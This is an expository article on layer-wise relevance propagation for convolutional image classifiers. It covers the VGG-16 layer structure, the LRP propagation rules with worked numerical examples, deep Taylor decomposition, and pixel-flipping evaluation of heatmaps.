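# Tracing how convolutional networks combine parts into objects with relevance propagation

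## Convolutional networks as layered graphs

A convolutional network is a neural network that classifies images by passing them through a stack of layers, each of which applies small learned filters to the output of the layer below. Such networks label photographs accurately, but a label such as "bird" doesn't show which hidden units represented the eye, the feathers or the branch under the bird's feet, or how those units combined to produce the answer. Relevance propagation is a family of methods for working this out. These methods pass shares of the network's output backward, layer by layer, until every hidden unit and every pixel has received one. The shares travel along the network's connections, so it helps to draw the network as a graph.

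### From pixels to a class score

A filter is a small grid of weights, often 3×3. The network places it over a patch of the image, multiplies each value in the patch by the matching weight, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. Then it shifts the filter by one position and repeats. The resulting grid of numbers is a channel, and a layer with 64 filters produces 64 channels. Each number in a channel is the activation of one neuron. ("Unit" can mean either a neuron or a whole channel.) Filters in higher layers work the same way, except that each one covers all the channels in the layer below, so a 3×3 filter over 512 channels has 4,608 weights.

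The network applies two simpler operations between the convolutions. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 square, which halves the width and height of every channel.

Much of the work on tracing parts and objects uses VGG-16, which Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) described in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*. They built it for the ImageNet challenge, a contest with 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. VGG-16 takes a colour image of 224×224 pixels and passes it through thirteen convolutional layers in five blocks, with a max-pooling step after each block. Three fully connected layers follow, in which every neuron takes every value from the previous layer as input. The last layer outputs a score for each of the 1,000 classes, and a final step called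 softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Relevance methods generally start from a class's score, since its probability also depends on the other 999 scores. The classes are more specific than "bird" and include "bee eater", a brightly coloured bird that appears again below.

VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, and newer networks easily outperform it. Researchers were still tracing it in 2026, probably in part because its layers form a sequence with no connections that skip layers.

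Later results refer to VGG-16's layers by names such as features.28, which come from a widely used software version and are explained in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vgg*. The code puts the convolutional part into one list called "features" and numbers every entry from zero, including each ReLU and pooling step. The three convolutions of the last block are therefore features.24, features.26 and features.28, with ReLUs in between, and features.30 is the final max-pooling step. A variant of VGG-16 adds batch normalization, which rescales each channel after its convolution. The extra entries shift the numbering, so in that variant features.30 is a convolution in the fourth block.

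| Block | Channels | Positions per channel | Convolutions in "features" | Same layers with batch normalization | Receptive field after the block's last convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 224×224 | 0, 2 | 0, 3 | 5 pixels |
| 2 | 128 | 112×112 | 5, 7 | 7, 10 | 14 pixels |
| 3 | 256 | 56×56 | 10, 12, 14 | 14, 17, 20 | 40 pixels |
| 4 | 512 | 28×28 | 17, 19, 21 | 24, 27, 30 | 92 pixels |
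| 5 | 512 | 14×14 | 24, 26, 28 | 34, 37, 40 | 196 pixels |

### Receptive fields

The last column gives the receptive field, the region of the input image that can affect a neuron's value. A neuron in the first layer depends on a 3×3 patch. A neuron in the second layer depends on 3×3 neurons of the first, whose patches overlap, so its own region is 5×5, and a third layer would make it 7×7. Pooling speeds this up, because after it one step in a channel covers two steps in the layer before. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give the general formula for a network with a single chain of layers:

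receptive field = 1 + Σ over layers of (filter width − 1) × (product of the strides of all earlier layers)

The stride is the step by which a filter or pooling window moves. It is 1 for VGG-16's convolutions and 2 for its pooling. For features.28, the sum is 196 pixels, most of the image's width.

That figure overstates how much of the input matters in practice. In a one-dimensional network with two layers of width-three filters whose weights all equal one, five pixels can affect the top neuron, but the middle pixel reaches it by three routes, its neighbours by two each and the outermost pixels by only one each. With more layers, these counts approach a bell curve. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows that in simplified networks with uniform or random weights, the width of the region with real influence grows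 only with the square root of the number of layers, while the nominal receptive field grows linearly. In the paper's experiments on artificial networks, the fitted exponent was 0.56, close to the theoretical 0.5. The effective region also widened during training, so the result for random weights is a poor guide to its exact size in a trained network.

In the bird photograph, an active neuron in features.28 near the bird's head has a receptive field that includes the eye, the feathers and probably the branch. Its position alone therefore does little to show which of them drove it. Finding out requires following its connections down through the earlier layers.

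### Nodes, edges and channels

Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, spell out the graph formally. Every neuron is a node, and an edge runs from neuron i to neuron j wherever the output of i enters the sum that j computes. The graph is directed and has no loops, since values only ever move toward the output. Each edge carries a contribution:

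contribution of i to j = activation of i × weight from i to j

Neuron j adds up its incoming contributions and applies ReLU. The graph represents a bias as an edge from an extra node whose value is always 1. A max-pooling neuron takes the maximum of its inputs instead of adding them.

Suppose a neuron has three inputs with activations 2, 0 and 1, and weights 0.5, 3 and −0.4. Multiplying each activation by its weight gives contributions of 1, 0 and −0.4, which add up to the neuron's value, 0.6. The second input has the largest weight but contributes nothing because its activation is 0. Weights are fixed after training, but contributions vary from image to image. Gibaru and Nyiri therefore define an active graph for each image, which keeps only the nodes with nonzero values and the edges with nonzero contributions. Output nodes are always kept, even if their value is zero.

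At the level of neurons the graph is far too large to read. A channel in features.28 has 14×14 neurons, and each of them reads a 3×3 window of every channel in features.26. Allowing for windows that hang over the border, one pair of channels has 1,600 edges between its neurons, and there are 512×512 such pairs, which makes about 419 million edges between two neighbouring convolutions. What makes the picture manageable is that a convolution reuses its filter everywhere. Those 1,600 edges share just nine weights, so it is natural to treat each channel as one node and bundle the edges:

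contribution of channel c to channel d = Σ over positions p in d, Σ over positions q in the window around p, of (activation of c at q × weight for the offset from p to q)

The bundle's sum discards position, so a lower channel that raises the upper one at the bird's head and lowers it at the branch can have a total near zero even though it had a large effect in both places. The sum also counts every position equally, including those where the upper channel is active but doesn't affect the class. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) also sums over positions, but it adds up relevance propagated down from a chosen class score, so positions that received no relevance contribute nothing.

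Neurons can also be grouped into nodes in other ways. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (2020) treats a convolutional network as a graph over the pixel grid, which keeps positions separate and merges the channels. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) define relevance for any set of neurons, such as a channel. For any choice of nodes, a path is a sequence with one node from each layer, and the number of paths grows quickly as layers are added. With channels as nodes, the last three convolutions of VGG-16 have 512×512×512, or about 134 million, paths.

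### Response, use and composition

Achtibat and colleagues examined channel 102 of features.28 in VGG-16, using a photograph that the network classifies as "bee eater". They named the channel "animal on branch". In features.26 and features.24, they found channels feeding into it that they associated with horizontal wood, a brown knobby texture, colourful feathers and colourful threads. This is nearly the kind of answer needed for the question about the bird, but it combines three claims that need separate evidence: what the channel responds to, what the network uses it for on this photograph, and which channels in the layer below it is built from.

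Researchers usually establish what a channel responds to by collecting the images, or crops of images, that activate it most across a large set, and then naming what they have in common. The name is a human judgement and may oversimplify what the channel responds to. *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (2018) starts from the observation that several different parts of an object may trigger the same filter, so activity on an eye does not show that a channel detects only eyes.

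A channel can respond strongly to an image without the network using it for a given class score. In the batch-normalized VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues compared four channels of features.40 that all respond to buttons or keys. All four were active on a photograph of a remote control. For the "remote control" score, however, the two channels for round buttons received mostly positive relevance, a channel for keyboard layouts received negative relevance, and channel 446 received none. On a laptop the signs nearly reversed, and channel 446 mattered for the class "typewriter keyboard". Activation and relevance can therefore differ, but this comparison doesn't show that relevance correctly identifies the channels the network uses, because the only evidence of use here is the relevance score itself. Switching channel 446 off and measuring the change in the class score would be a more direct check.

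The edges entering a channel from below show its composition, meaning which lower channels supplied it on this photograph. Composition also varies from image to image. Achtibat and colleagues point out that different paths through the network may activate channel 102, and that feathers or threads together with horizontal structures happened to do so for the bee eater. Another animal on another branch could activate the same channel through other parts. A list of the lower channels also doesn't determine what the upper channel responds to. Feathers plus horizontal wood might yield a detector for birds on branches, or one that is active whenever either is present, and the list would be the same.

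### Heatmaps, ablation and faithfulness

Most explanations of image classifiers are presented as a heatmap, an image that shows the relevance of each pixel. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Montavon, Samek and Müller obtain a pixel's score by adding the scores of its red, green and blue values. Some heatmaps show sensitivity, which is how steeply the class score changes when a pixel changes. Others divide the class score itself among the pixels, and the image alone does not reveal which quantity it shows. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a car detector, where sensitivity shows what would make the image more or less of a car, while dividing the score shows what makes it a car. A pixel whose value is zero can have a high sensitivity and still contribute nothing to the score, so both maps may be correct and look quite different.

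Ablation is the usual way to check such a map against the network. The experimenter sets a pixel, neuron or channel to zero or some other neutral value, runs the network again and measures how much the output changes. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) classes methods that modify something and analyse the outcome as interventions, separate from methods that capture associations. Interventions provide stronger evidence, but they can still mislead. Zero may be a value that never occurs when the network processes ordinary photographs. And if two channels both carry information about the bird's eye, removing either one may barely change the score even though the network used both.

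Faithfulness is agreement between an explanation and what the network computes. Xiong and colleagues, for example, measure it by correlating the relevance of groups of neurons with the effect that neutralising those groups has on the output. Plausibility is agreement between an explanation and what a person expects, and it is much easier to achieve. An edge detector with no connection to the network will trace the outline of the bird. Plausibility is most misleading when the network relies on something it should not, such as a watermark on many training photographs of one class. Most viewers would then accept an incorrect heatmap that covers the object and think the faithful one was mistaken because it highlights the watermark.

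In a user study by Achtibat and colleagues, the group most confident in its judgements was barely more accurate than chance. The researchers trained two image classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the picture. Groups of 25 people, each shown a different kind of explanation, judged whether the border had influenced the prediction. One group saw maps from Integrated Gradients, a method that builds heatmaps from sensitivities. They recognised the border's influence 53.7% of the time and correctly ruled it out 49.7% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. They also reported the highest confidence of any group, about 77%, and their maps were among the two kinds rated clearest. People who saw explanations split up by channel did far better, at 89.1% and 72.6%, but rated those explanations the least clear. The researchers had invented the channel-based method themselves,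 and the study tested what people could read off the maps, so a faithful map that is hard to read could also have done badly.

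## 2015 to 2017: rules for passing relevance backward

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides up a class score using the contributions carried by the edges of the layered graph. LRP gives the output neuron a relevance equal to its score, splits that relevance among the neuron's inputs in proportion to their contributions, and repeats the split layer by layer down to the pixels. In their 2017 overview, Montavon and colleagues credit Landecker and colleagues with an earlier propagation method for hierarchical networks.

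### What earlier methods left unanswered

By 2015, researchers could already run a network backward with deconvolution, a method by Zeiler and Fergus. It sends a unit's activation back down through the filters and applies ReLU on the way to keep the intermediate maps non-negative. This produces a pattern of pixels that looks like whatever excited the unit. In *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) object that the pixel values have no defined meaning beyond forming a pattern people can interpret. The pattern doesn't show how much of a "rooster" score came from the comb. Bach and colleagues write that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) tries to reconstruct the decision, whereas deconvolution tries to reconstruct the image.

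Gradients measure how sensitive the class score is to each pixel, and the squared derivatives add up to the squared length of the gradient, not to the score. Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that, for a linear classifier, the derivative for each pixel is that pixel's weight, which is the same for every image. Bach and colleagues wanted to explain a prediction relative to the points where the classifier is undecided, and the gradient at an image need not point toward the nearest of these. They concluded that derivatives taken at the image itself were no use for their purpose, but this conclusion is in tension with what others soon proved about their basic rule.

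### The basic rule and conservation

Take a neuron j and a neuron i in the layer below. Write a_i for the activation of i, w_ij for the weight from i to j, and b_j for the bias of j. The contribution of i to j, and the value of j before ReLU, are

z_ij = a_i × w_ij

z_j = (Σ over inputs i of z_ij) + b_j

Suppose j already has relevance R_j. It passes a message to each input:

R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) × R_j

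The relevance of i is the sum of the messages that arrive from all the neurons it feeds:

R_i = Σ over j of R_{i←j}

Later papers call this rule LRP-0. ReLU needs no rule of its own because an inactive neuron has activation 0, so it contributes nothing to the next layer and receives no relevance to pass back. For max-pooling, Bach and colleagues gave all the relevance to the largest value in the window, while Montavon and colleagues later preferred to share it in proportion to the activations.

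The neuron from the previous section has contributions of 1, 0 and −0.4 and a value of 0.6. If its relevance is 3, the fractions give its inputs 5, 0 and −2, which add up to 3. The third input gets negative relevance because it lowered the neuron's value, and the first gets more relevance than the neuron itself has.

That is true in general when there is no bias. Adding up the relevance of the whole lower layer and swapping the order of the sums gives

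Σ_i R_i = Σ_i Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) × R_j = Σ_j R_j × (Σ_i z_ij) / z_j = Σ_j R_j

because the contributions to j sum to z_j. The same argument applies at every layer, so the pixel relevances add up to the class score. This is conservation. In their 2017 overview, Montavon and colleagues compare it to an electrical circuit, where the current entering each junction equals the current leaving it.

The last step fails if neuron j has a bias, because the messages from j then sum to R_j × (1 − b_j / z_j). With a bias of 0.4, the example neuron's value rises to 1 and its inputs receive only 60% of its relevance. With a bias of −0.2, its value falls to 0.4 and they receive 150%. Counting the bias as an extra node with its own share, as in the layered graph, conserves the total relevance again, but that share can be large and never reaches a pixel. For example, if a network outputs 1 − ReLU(1 − a1 − a2)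 and both inputs are 1, the hidden neuron is off and the output is 1. LRP-0 assigns all of this output to the output neuron's bias, although setting both inputs to zero would reduce the output to 0.

The rule also produces very large relevance values when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, if the contributions are 1 and −0.99, z_j is 0.01, and the inputs receive 100 times and −99 times the neuron's relevance. To limit this, Bach and colleagues moved the denominator away from zero by a small amount ε, called the stabiliser, but this loses some relevance at each layer.

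### A worked graph

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to follow completely. Its inputs are a1 = 1 and a2 = 2, and it has no biases.

h1 = ReLU(a1 + a2) = 3

h2 = ReLU(2 × a1 − 0.5 × a2) = 1

output = h1 + 2 × h2 = 5

The output's relevance is 5. Its contributions from below are 3 and 2, so h1 receives 3 and h2 receives 2.

LRP-0 now divides the relevance of h1 and h2 between a1 and a2. The contributions to h1 are 1 and 2, so a1 gets 1 and a2 gets 2. The contributions to h2 are 2 and −1, which sum to 1. Since h2 has relevance 2, LRP-0 doubles each contribution, so a1 gets 4 and a2 gets −2. In total, a1 has relevance 5 and a2 has relevance 0.

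Another rule, z-plus, ignores negative contributions. It divides the relevance of h1 as before, but gives all of h2's relevance to a1, the only input that raised h2. The total relevance is 3 for a1 and 2 for a2.

Both answers add up to 5, so conservation alone can't determine which is better, even though one assigns no relevance to the second input and the other assigns it 40% of the score.

Ablation doesn't show which rule is right here either. Setting a1 to zero lowers the output from 5 to 2, a drop of 3. Setting a2 to zero leaves the output at 5, because h1 falls by 2 while h2, which has twice the weight, rises by 1. LRP-0 matches the ablation of a2, and z-plus matches the ablation of a1. No rule that conserves relevance could match both, since the two drops add up to 3 and the relevances must add up to 5.

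### LRP-0 is gradient times input

A shorter way to derive the LRP-0 result for this graph is to multiply each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. The derivative is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 for a1 and 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 for a2, so the products are again 5 and 0.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proved that this happens in every ReLU network, provided the denominators include the biases and the stabiliser shrinks to zero. The proof works down from the top. The output neuron's relevance is its own value, and its derivative with respect to itself is 1, so there relevance equals activation times derivative. Suppose the same holds for every neuron j in some layer, with g_j standing for the derivative of the class score with respect to a_j:

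R_j = a_j × g_j

For an active neuron a_j equals z_j, and the two cancel in the rule:

R_i = Σ over active j of (a_i × w_ij / z_j) × z_j × g_j = a_i × Σ over active j of w_ij × g_j

By the chain rule, that last sum is the derivative of the class score with respect to a_i. The property therefore holds for the layer below, and for each layer down to the pixels. It also holds through max-pooling if the largest value is assigned all the relevance, since the gradient also goes only to that value.

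So the heatmaps that Bach and colleagues computed for ReLU networks with their unstabilised rule were gradient-times-input maps, even though they had reservations about derivatives. Multiplying by the input partly addresses those reservations, because it makes the scores depend on what is in the image. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) points to one remaining weakness, saturation, where the output has levelled off and small changes to the inputs no longer affect it, as in the bias example above. The paper also used gradient times input in place of LRP in its experiments, partly because its authors knew of no GPU implementation of LRP.

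The equality depends on ReLU. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) states it only for networks that use only ReLU activations. Bach and colleagues intended their rule for functions that are zero at zero, which include ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) repeats a finding by Ancona and colleagues that LRP becomes erratic for functions that are not zero at zero. For example, a sigmoid neuron outputs 0.5 when its net input is zero, so it can have high relevance while the denominator of its messages is close to zero.

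In deep networks, the gradient changes abruptly between very similar images, which makes LRP-0's relevance scores noisy. Samek and colleagues advise using LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the very top layers of a network. Most of the other rules deliberately differ from it.

### The other rules

The table gives the share of R_j that each rule sends to input i. A superscript plus denotes the positive part of a number, and a superscript minus denotes the negative part. The last two columns show each rule applied between the inputs and hidden neurons of the worked graph, with the hidden relevances fixed at 3 and 2.

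| Rule | Share of R_j sent to input i | Typical use | a1 and a2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | z_ij / z_j | Top layers | 5 and 0 | 5 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 1 | z_ij / (z_j + ε), or z_j − ε if z_j is negative | Fully connected layers | 2.75 and 0.5 | 3.25 |
| Alpha-beta, with α = 2, β = 1 | α × z⁺_ij / Σ z⁺ − β × z⁻_ij / Σ z⁻ | Convolutional layers | 6 and 2 | 8 |
| z-plus | z⁺_ij / Σ z⁺ | Convolutional layers | 3 and 2 | 5 |
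| Gamma, with γ = 1 | a_i × (w_ij + γ × w⁺_ij) / Σ of the same | Convolutional layers | 3.67 and 1.33 | 5 |
| Flat | 1 / number of inputs | Coarser heatmaps | 2.5 and 2.5 | 5 |
| w-squared | w_ij² / Σ w² | First layer, any real inputs | 3.38 and 1.62 | 5 |
| z-box, inputs from 0 to 4 | (z_ij − low × w⁺_ij − high × w⁻_ij) / Σ of the same | First layer, pixels | 2.33 and 2.67 | 5 |

The epsilon rule began as a fix for numerical instability, but it also reduces the relevance passed back through neurons whose contributions nearly cancel. It multiplies each LRP-0 message by |z_j| / (|z_j| + ε), which is close to 1 when a neuron's net input is large and close to 0 when its contributions cancel. On a network trained on ImageNet, Bach and colleagues found that ε = 0.01 gave finer-grained heatmaps with more negative relevance than ε = 100. They suggested that near-cancelling neurons produce much of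 the negative relevance, though they had checked this on only a few images.

The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. Bach and colleagues required α + β = 1 and used α = 2 with β = −1. Later papers write the minus sign into the formula and require α − β = 1, so the same setting becomes α = 2, β = 1. This setting fixes the ratio of negative to positive messages at one to two for each neuron. The neuron h1 has no negative contributions, so it sends out double its positive share with nothing to offset it, which produces the surplus in the table's total of 8. A neuron in a real convolutional layer has hundreds or thousands of inputs and is unlikely to lack negative contributions, so the surplus should seldom matter there.

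Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z-plus rule, which Zhang and colleagues also used in excitation backprop. It has no free parameters and never divides by a near-zero difference. Starting from a positive score, it produces only positive relevance, so it cannot show that anything in the image counted against the class. Critics have also argued that its results can become insensitive to which class is being explained. The gamma rule, introduced in 2019, equals LRP-0 when γ = 0 and approaches z-plus as γ grows.

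The flat rule ignores activations and weights. Using it below a certain layer produces a heatmap that shows the receptive fields of the relevant neurons in that layer, but not which pixels inside those fields mattered. The w-squared and z-box rules are for the first layer, where inputs can be negative and the reasoning behind z-plus no longer applies. In the z-box rule, "low" and "high" are the smallest and largest values a pixel can take.

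Most of these rules can be implemented in the same four steps. The code in *Tutorial* (Montavon, 2016) runs the layer forward with modified weights to get the denominators, divides each neuron's relevance by its denominator, sends the quotients back through the layer with the ordinary gradient routine, and multiplies the result by the activations. A whole heatmap therefore takes about as much computation as one backward pass in training. Practitioners commonly combine several rules in one network, and this combination is called a composite.

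Six of the eight rows in the table conserve relevance exactly, yet they give the second input anywhere from none to more than half of the score, and z-box ranks it above the first. Bach and colleagues knew that conservation was a weak requirement. They defined LRP as a set of constraints that many algorithms could satisfy, including bad ones. In one of their examples, a linear classifier's score is divided among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. This conserves the total, but every input gets the same sign as the score, so evidence against the class looks like evidence for it. Montavon and colleagues mention an even worse scheme that assigns the entire score to the first pixel of every image. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which applies such methods to weather and climate problems, still treats the rule for each layer as a design choice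 that its user should justify.

### Deep Taylor decomposition

Bach and colleagues left open whether mathematical analysis could justify dividing relevance in proportion to weighted activations. Montavon and colleagues proposed an answer later the same year, starting from the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a reference point by a linear one:

f(x) ≈ f(x̃) + Σ over pixels p of (derivative of f with respect to p, taken at x̃) × (x_p − x̃_p)

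If f is zero at the reference point x̃, then x̃ is a root point, and the terms of the sum divide the score among the pixels. A good root point is an image with the object removed and little else changed. For a photograph of a building, it might be the same photograph with the building blurred.

Finding such a point for a whole network is hard. The search is expensive and may get stuck. It may also end at an image that looks identical to the original but happens to fool the network, and the difference between two such images explains nothing to a person. Montavon and colleagues therefore applied the expansion to one neuron at a time. They assumed that the relevance of neuron j is its activation times a positive number c_j that stays roughly constant:

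R_j = a_j × c_j

To find a root point, start from the actual activations of the layer below and move in some direction v until neuron j reaches zero. Each input then has the reference value a_i − t × v_i, where t = z_j / Σ w_ij v_i. Substituting this into the expansion gives

R_{i←j} = (w_ij × v_i / Σ over inputs of w_ij × v_i) × R_j

Different directions produce different rules. Moving all the activations toward zero, with v_i = a_i, gives LRP-0 without the bias in the denominator. Moving only the inputs with positive weights gives z-plus. Taking the shortest path to zero, with v_i = w_ij, gives w-squared, but that path may pass through negative activations, which ReLU never produces.

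In the worked graph, LRP-0 and z-plus disagreed only at h2, because they use different root points, the reference inputs against which each rule compares the actual ones. The actual inputs are 1 and 2, and LRP-0 compares them with 0 and 0. Z-plus compares them with 0.5 and 2, because lowering a1 to 0.5 is enough to switch h2 off. The second input is 2 in both cases, so it gets no relevance from h2 under z-plus. Samek and colleagues use this reasoning to argue for epsilon and gamma over LRP-0 in deep networks, because those two rules have root points closer to the actual activations and bring fewer irrelevant differences into the explanation.

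Montavon and colleagues proved that the w-squared, z-plus and z-box rules conserve relevance and never make it negative in a network with one hidden layer, summed outputs and no positive biases (z-plus also needs non-negative inputs). They then trained such a network on pairs of handwritten digits to output 100 if one of the two was a 0, 1, 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. With w-squared and z-box, the pixel relevances added up to the output, as proved. A Taylor expansion of the whole network around a nearby root lost a large part of the output, and squared gradients put a good deal of relevance on the empty border of the image. The new rules gave similar-looking heatmaps on every network without tuning, while the best parameters for the earlier LRP rules changed from one network to the next. But the LRP heatmaps were sharper and tended to put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image.

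For deeper networks, the justification relies on approximations. The number c_j depends on the activations below it, but it is treated as constant on the argument that two nested sums weaken this dependence. Large trained networks also have positive biases, which the theory does not allow. Montavon and colleagues treated these biases as extra neurons that could absorb relevance.

Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, found these foundations weak. A ReLU network is linear within any region where its gradient is constant, and the expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf proved that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the region where the root point may lie. They then computed the root points for a small random network with three layers of ten neurons. With the gamma rule at γ = 1,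 the gradient at the root point matched the gradient at the input in only 38.7% of cases, while the theory requires 100%. In 13.85% of cases the network's output was the same at the root point as at the input, so that root point could not explain the output at all. The network was tiny and untrained, so these percentages are weak evidence about VGG-16, but one network is enough for the counterexample Sixt and Landgraf wanted. They also expect deeper networks to do worse, since the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth.

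Their other objection is theoretical. If the root points stay put when the input changes slightly, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to a form of gradient times input, which it was supposed to improve on. If the root points move with the input, the relevance also depends on how they move, and the theory restricts this movement so little that it could justify any explanation. They contrast this with Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a payoff among players that is uniquely determined by four axioms.

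The worked graph supports them on uniqueness. There, c_j is constant without any approximation because the output is a weighted sum of h1 and h2, yet both root points for h2 are still available and lead to different answers. Deep Taylor decomposition helps identify what comparison a rule makes and exclude references with impossible activations. It doesn't show that the comparison is the right one for a given network, so the case for a rule has to come from testing its results.

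### The first heatmaps and the scores on the way

Researchers first judged the heatmaps mostly by eye. Bach and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and found that the blank space at the top of an open "4" counted in favour of "4" and against "9", which has a stroke there. In photographs, relevance fell on a rooster's comb and on a tabby cat's fur, but also on the road beneath the cat, which had a similar colour and texture. They took the cat example as a reason not to grade heatmaps by how well they outline the object. They acknowledged that it was unclear how to judge a heatmap other than by looking at it, and proposed flipping the most relevant pixels as a start.

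The backward pass scores every hidden neuron before it reaches the pixels. In the worked graph, h1 and h2 received their scores of 3 and 2 before either input received one. In VGG-16, the pass gives every channel of features.28 a score at each position. Montavon's tutorial code stores the relevance of every layer of VGG-16 for a photograph of a castle. To display a hidden layer, it adds up the scores of all the channels at each position, so the picture shows where the relevance was but not which channel held it. In their 2017 overview, Montavon and colleagues noted that keeping only the relevance that flows through a chosen neuron or channel could separate parts of an explanation that the heatmap mixes together. Most early users kept only the pixel heatmap.

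## 2015 to 2025: testing relevance by deletion and against known answers

If a heatmap correctly ranks the pixels a class score depends on, destroying the top-ranked pixels should lower the score faster than destroying others. Bach and colleagues tested this on black-and-white images of handwritten digits when they introduced LRP, flipping pixels from one colour to the other. They also tested negative relevance. For an image of a "3", they computed the relevance for the class "8" and flipped the pixels with the most negative values, which should count against an "8". Partway through the flipping, the network classified the image as an "8". Turning a "4" into a "9" worked less well. The result was a noisy blob on a stick, and the score for "9" rose only moderately.

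### Pixel flipping and its curve

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*, extended pixel flipping to colour photographs. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the image into small squares and rank them by relevance.
2. Replace all the pixels in the top-ranked square with random values.
3. Run the network again and record the score of the class it originally predicted.
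4. Move to the next square in the ranking, leaving the earlier ones destroyed.

The recorded scores form a curve that falls as more of the image disappears. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) summarises it as an average drop:

AOPC = average over images of [1 / (L + 1) × Σ from k = 0 to L of (f(x_0) − f(x_k))]

Here f(x_0) is the class score of the intact image, f(x_k) is the score after k squares have been deleted, and L is the number of steps. An early drop in the score counts again at every later step, so a heatmap gets a high AOPC by ranking first the squares whose deletion lowers the score most. The formula uses only the order of the squares, not their relevance values.

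Samek and colleagues compared LRP with deconvolution and with sensitivity maps, which show the size of the gradient at each pixel. They used two networks with the same design of five convolutional and three fully connected layers. One was trained on ImageNet's classes and the other on 205 types of scene from the MIT Places collection. They tested 5,040 photographs from each of ImageNet, MIT Places and SUN397, another collection of scenes. Each step filled a 9×9-pixel square, or 0.157% of the image, with random values, so 100 steps destroyed 15.7% of the image. They repeated the random filling ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

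LRP had the highest AOPC on all three sets of images, followed by deconvolution. On SUN397, sensitivity maps did worse than a random order. LRP's epsilon rule scored slightly higher than its alpha-beta rule with the settings from the original LRP paper, which had not been tuned for this test. In further runs with squares from 1×1 to 19×19 pixels, ε = 1 did better than a much larger ε.

Deconvolution beat sensitivity only when the squares were 9×9 pixels or larger. Samek and colleagues suggest this is because deconvolution maps mostly look like the network's filters, which are up to 11 pixels wide, so a large square removes a filter's whole response while a small one barely affects it. AOPC also rose as a network improved during training, so it can be used to compare heatmaps for one network but not across networks.

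The preprint *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) also reports the average file size of the heatmaps as a measure of noise. On ImageNet, the averages were 154 KB for LRP, 164 KB for deconvolution and 177 KB for sensitivity maps. A small file is weak evidence of quality, since a blank heatmap would have the smallest file.

### Different relevances with the same score

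In the worked graph, with inputs a1 = 1 and a2 = 2 and an output of 5, LRP-0 gave relevances of 5 and 0, and z-plus gave 3 and 2. Both rules rank a1 above a2, so a ranking score would not show how much they differ. The ablation results agreed with LRP-0 only on a2 and with z-plus only on a1.

Both rules rank a1 first. Deleting a1 and then a2 lowers the output from 5 to 2 to 0, so the drops are 0, 3 and 5, and the AOPC is 8/3 (about 2.67). The epsilon, alpha-beta, gamma and w-squared rules also rank a1 first, so they get the same score, although the six rules give a2 anywhere from 0% to 40% of the relevance. The z-box rule ranks a2 first and gets 1.67, because deleting a2 alone leaves the output at 5.

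Comparing the relevances with the sizes of the drops would reveal more, but the drops depend on the order of deletion. If a1 is deleted first, the output drops by 3 and then by 2, which are the z-plus relevances for a1 and a2. If a2 is deleted first, it drops by 0 and then by 5, which are the LRP-0 relevances for a2 and a1. In a larger network, the drops and relevances need not match. The two rules differ in how they assign 2 units of the output that either input can supply without the other. A separate number for each input can't express this overlap, and methods for whole paths are meant to score joint effects of this kind.

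### The objection that deleted images are unnatural

A photograph covered with squares of random colour is unlike anything in the training data. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) warn in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that a network's output on such images may be unreliable. The score may fall because evidence has gone, or because the squares disturb the network. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) add in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* that a blanked-out patch can still affect the decision through its shape and position, as when a bird-shaped hole is still evidence of a bird.

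Samek and colleagues filled the deleted regions with random colours because they wanted to see how the network behaves away from ordinary images. They also worried that a model for generating realistic patches would introduce its own biases. Other experimenters fill the regions with black or an average colour, or blur them.

The value used to replace a deleted input can reverse the result. Suppose the inputs of the worked graph range from 0 to 4, and deletion means setting an input to the midpoint, 2. Replacing a1 now raises the output from 5 to 10, so the input that seemed to supply most of the score appears to lower it. Replacing a2 changes nothing, because it was already 2. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of dividing up a prediction involves such choices, and that researchers should report them along with the heatmap.

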